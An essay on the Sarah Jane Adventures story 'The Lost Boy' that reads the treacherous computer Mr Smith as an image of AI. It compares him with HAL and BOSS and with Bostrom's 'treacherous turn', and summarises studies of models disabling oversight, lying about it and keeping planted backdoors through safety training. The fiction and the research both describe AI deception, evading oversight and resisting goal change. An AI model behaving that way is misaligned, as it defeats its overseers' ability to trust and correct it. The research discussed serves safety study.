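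Mr Smith seems to be a natural creature who only looks manufactured. Sarah Jane built the computer to the crystal's design, but nobody in the story built the mind. Strictly speaking, the artificial intelligence in the household is Luke. The Bane made him for their own purpose, and Byard describes him as a genetically engineered "Archetype" who defies his programming to help Sarah Jane save the world. Alan even compares him to Frankenstein's monster. The finale therefore contrasts Mr Smith with a manufactured boy who turned out well.

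Still, Sarah Jane treats Mr Smith as a computer. She calls him up when she wants something, takes his readings as fact and, in the end, resets his purpose with an order. Whatever he is made of, he works well enough as a picture of how somebody might live with an AI.

### HAL and BOSS

The obvious comparison is with HAL 9000, the computer that runs the spaceship in Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968). In *2001*, an essay for the Australian screen museum ACMI, Walsh (2020) points out that HAL's makers gave him a personality so that he could keep two astronauts company. HAL compliments one on his drawings and thanks the other for an enjoyable game of chess. He then murders four of the crew and tries to kill the fifth, speaking in the same soothing voice throughout. Mr Smith has some of the same manners, even while holding Clyde prisoner.

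Both computers also boast of their reliability. HAL tells an interviewer that no computer of his type has ever made a mistake or distorted information, which turns out to be false. Mr Smith's claim leaves out distorting information and may well be true.

HAL and Mr Smith differ most in where their hostility comes from. Walsh describes HAL as slipping into "paranoid psychosis", and Kubrick's film never fully explains it. HAL reports a fault that the astronauts can't find, they discuss disconnecting him, and he reads their lips and starts killing. The 1984 sequel, *2010*, explains that officials had ordered him to hide the mission's true purpose from the astronauts, and he could not reconcile this with being built to report information accurately. So HAL's human employers created the problem, and without their secret he might not have become hostile. Sarah Jane gave Mr Smith no contradictory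 orders, and he wanted to break open the Earth before he first spoke to her.

*Doctor Who* had rogue computers of its own. In "The Green Death" (1973), the Doctor investigates a chemical company in Wales whose waste is killing miners and breeding giant maggots. Its computer, BOSS (Bimorphic Organisational Systems Supervisor), really runs the company. The managing director, Stevens, has linked his brain to BOSS, which has learned from him that humans are creative because they are illogical. BOSS has become illogical too, and it hums, jokes and gloats while it prepares to connect to other computers and take control of humanity.

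BOSS's ambition grows out of its job, which is to make the company efficient and profitable. It extends this aim to the rest of the world without much regard for the people in it. BOSS resembles the AI in present-day arguments more closely than Mr Smith does, because its makers gave it the aim and then lost control of how far it went. Mr Smith is defeated by being made to forget who he is, but BOSS is defeated when the Doctor uses a blue crystal to free Stevens from the computer's influence. Stevens remembers that he is a person and destroys BOSS and himself.

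HAL and BOSS raise the question of how people come to build something that turns on them. "The Lost Boy" avoids that question because Mr Smith is a Xylok disguised as a machine. Sarah Jane's error was closer to letting a stranger into her home without checking his background.

### Does he make a treacherous turn?

Seven years after the broadcast, in *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom named a strategy very like Mr Smith's the "treacherous turn". An AI behaves cooperatively while it is weak, and increasingly so as it gets smarter. Once it is strong enough, it strikes "without warning or provocation" and begins to reshape the world according to its own final values.

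Bostrom was answering a natural proposal for making AI safe, which is to confine a new system, watch it and release it if it behaves well. He objects that a system with bad aims has the same reason to behave well as one with good aims, at least while its keepers can still switch it off. A clever enough system would realise this, so its good behaviour would be weak evidence of what it will do when they can no longer stop it.

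Mr Smith broadly fits this pattern. He has a hidden aim from the start, earns Sarah Jane's trust through good service, and turns on her when he has what he needs. Several fans have described the same pattern without using Bostrom's term. Behr writes that he was biding his time until the right moment, and TV Tropes says he was waiting for a chance to make his move. Well Eye Never's *Doctor Who Review* (2024), a blog post on the first two series, also describes him as biding his time on a mission of his own.

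The details fit less well. Bostrom's AI becomes dangerous because its intelligence outgrows that of its keepers, but Mr Smith shows no sign of getting cleverer. He lacks a piece of equipment, which other people have to build and bring to him. His treachery is more ordinary, like that of an embezzler waiting for access to the money.

He also gives himself away too soon. Sarah Jane had yet to bring him the headset, so he could have told Clyde that the birthday photograph was genuine. The confession is defensible because Clyde later proves useful as a hostage, but it is hard to defend his speech to Sarah Jane in the attic, which gives her time to open K-9's safe. A villain's gloating helps a children's television audience follow the plot, but an AI of the kind Bostrom imagines would have no reason to gloat.

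A more important difference is that nobody trained Mr Smith. Bostrom worries about people who try to give a machine good aims and fail without noticing. Sarah Jane could not try, because the crystal already had its aim when it arrived. She might have detected that aim, but building the computer more carefully would not have changed it.

Bostrom expects a capable AI to resist any change to its final goals. Mr Smith does resist, with a gun, until his memory starts to fail, and then Sarah Jane needs only one sentence to change his goal. It helps the plot that he still remembers how to move the Moon after forgetting why he wanted to.

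### Assistants outside the attic

Few viewers in 2007 can have owned anything like Mr Smith. The first iPhone went on sale in Britain three days before part one was shown, and it had no talking assistant. Mr Smith's ability to deflect a meteorite is still fanciful, but his access to Sarah Jane's affairs looks less so now that people let AI agents read their email, search the web and spend money for them.

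Unlike Mr Smith, these systems get their character from training. Developers train a model on an enormous amount of human writing and then train it further to behave as they want, and any bad aim it ends up with comes from that process. Luke is again the better likeness here, since the Bane grew him from scans of ordinary people. Users do steer a model with ordinary sentences, much as Sarah Jane does with Mr Smith at the end, but an instruction doesn't erase what the model learned in training.

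Researchers have tested AI models for the false reports and hidden behaviour that made Mr Smith dangerous. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), the safety group Apollo Research gave models a goal and let them discover during the task that their developers wanted something else. Some tried to disable the developers' oversight. When the researchers questioned OpenAI's o1 about what it had done, it kept up the deception in most of its answers. The test was staged and its instructions pushed the models hard towards the goal, but o1 came up with the false account itself.

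In Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues tested whether further training removes hidden behaviour. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the habit. Training that searched for the bad behaviour taught some models to recognise the trigger better and hide what they would do. Because the researchers had planted the habit, the experiment doesn't show that such habits arise unaided, but it does suggest that a model can behave well throughout safety training and still misbehave when the trigger appears. Developers have long since replaced the models in both experiments, but neither result gives much reason to expect a fix as quick as Alan's disk.

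### What reviewers saw in it

In 2007, "AI" in a headline about "The Lost Boy" meant the Appreciation Index, as it did in Marcus' ratings report. Reviewers were mostly interested in Luke. Ben Rawson-Jones, who reviewed part one for the entertainment site Digital Spy, was struck by how dark the series had become and how often it dealt with human loss. He was sorry to see the Slitheen back and would have preferred the evil nuns from an earlier story.

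The makers had encouraged the same reading by naming the story after *The Lost Boy*, Dave Pelzer's memoir of growing up in foster care after his mother abused him. Byard, who reads the whole series as a study of parenting, notes that the episode doesn't reveal its aliens until after Luke's supposed father has threatened him and locked him up. Until then, it could be a story about an abusive parent, with no science fiction to soften it.

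Byard also proposes that, in the series, only those who threaten and exploit children are beyond redemption. Mr Smith is an awkward exception, because he threatens to kill one boy in order to exploit another, yet he is back in the family by the closing scene. The virus may make his return acceptable. The person who did those things has largely gone, so the characters can forgive Mr Smith without having to forgive that person.

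Behr spends most of his review on Sarah Jane, who has learned over the series to open her heart and now loses the son who taught her. He finds it gut-wrenching to watch her close up again. He gives Mr Smith only a few sentences, treating him as a mere program and saying that he doesn't need much of a backstory. Behr is judging how much explanation a television villain needs, and he draws no lesson about real computers.

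Other fans enjoyed the betrayal as a twist. A 2011 fan blog post titled *The Sarah Jane Adventures* praises the "glorious upheaval of the cosy family" and gives the story nine out of ten. A viewer wrote on TARDIS Guide in April 2024 that it may have the best cliffhanger of anything related to *Doctor Who*. Well Eye Never welcomes hearing Alexander Armstrong, whom British viewers know best as an affable quiz host, play the bad guy for a change.

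The review that comes closest to discussing AI was posted on the same site in March 2025 by MrColdStream, who calls Mr Smith an AI and says that until now he had differed from *Doctor Who*'s many rogue ones. The reviewer blames his crimes on a "hidden program" rather than malice, and likes the ending because a program can be corrected. This view is kinder than the story supports, since Mr Smith laughs alone in the attic after capturing Clyde. Most of the review, though, is about Luke's absence, the Slitheen and Elisabeth Sladen's acting.

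None of these later reviews treats the story as a warning about computers, and there is little in the script to support that reading. Millennium Effect notes that Alan mentions the *Terminator* films, in which a defence computer tries to wipe out humanity, but treats the reference mainly as proof that he is a geek.

### Has it influenced anyone?

Nobody seems to have used "The Lost Boy" in the debate about AI, though writers have drawn on *Doctor Who*. Uncanny Magazine's *Doctor Who in an Exciting Adventure with AI Slop 1969 AD* connects machine-written text with a 1960s story about a captive author who turns out endless fiction. That story suits a current complaint. A story about a crystal that pretends to be a computer is harder to apply, and fewer people remember a children's spin-off.

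Stephen Cave, Kanta Dihal and Sarah Dillon argue that stories about intelligent machines form the background against which people develop and judge real ones, and Goody and Mackay (2023) follow them in a chapter on AI and surveillance in *The X-Files*. The Royal Society made a similar case in *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018). It found that popular stories tend towards extremes of hope and fear and too often give intelligent machines human bodies, and it warned that this could distort public debate and regulation. The second criticism does not apply to Mr Smith, who is a screen in a chimney.

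In *Hopes and fears for intelligent machines in fiction and reality* (2019), Cave and Dihal examined some 300 works and sorted the stories more finely, into four hopes, each paired with a fear. One hope is that machines will give their owners power over enemies, and the matching fear is that the machines will rise up. Mr Smith fits this pair, since Sarah Jane relies on him to defend the Earth and he turns the same abilities against it.

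It is much harder to show that fiction changes what people believe. In *Scary Robots* (2019), Cave, Kate Coughlan and Dihal described these eight hopes and fears to 1,078 people in Britain, and only two of the eight aroused more excitement than concern. So the fears in the stories are also common among the public. But the survey doesn't show whether people got them from films and television or whether writers were drawing on worries their audience already had, let alone what effect one serial had. The children CBBC was aiming at in 2007 are now about 25 to 31, and no researcher appears to have asked them whether Mr Smith made them warier of computers.
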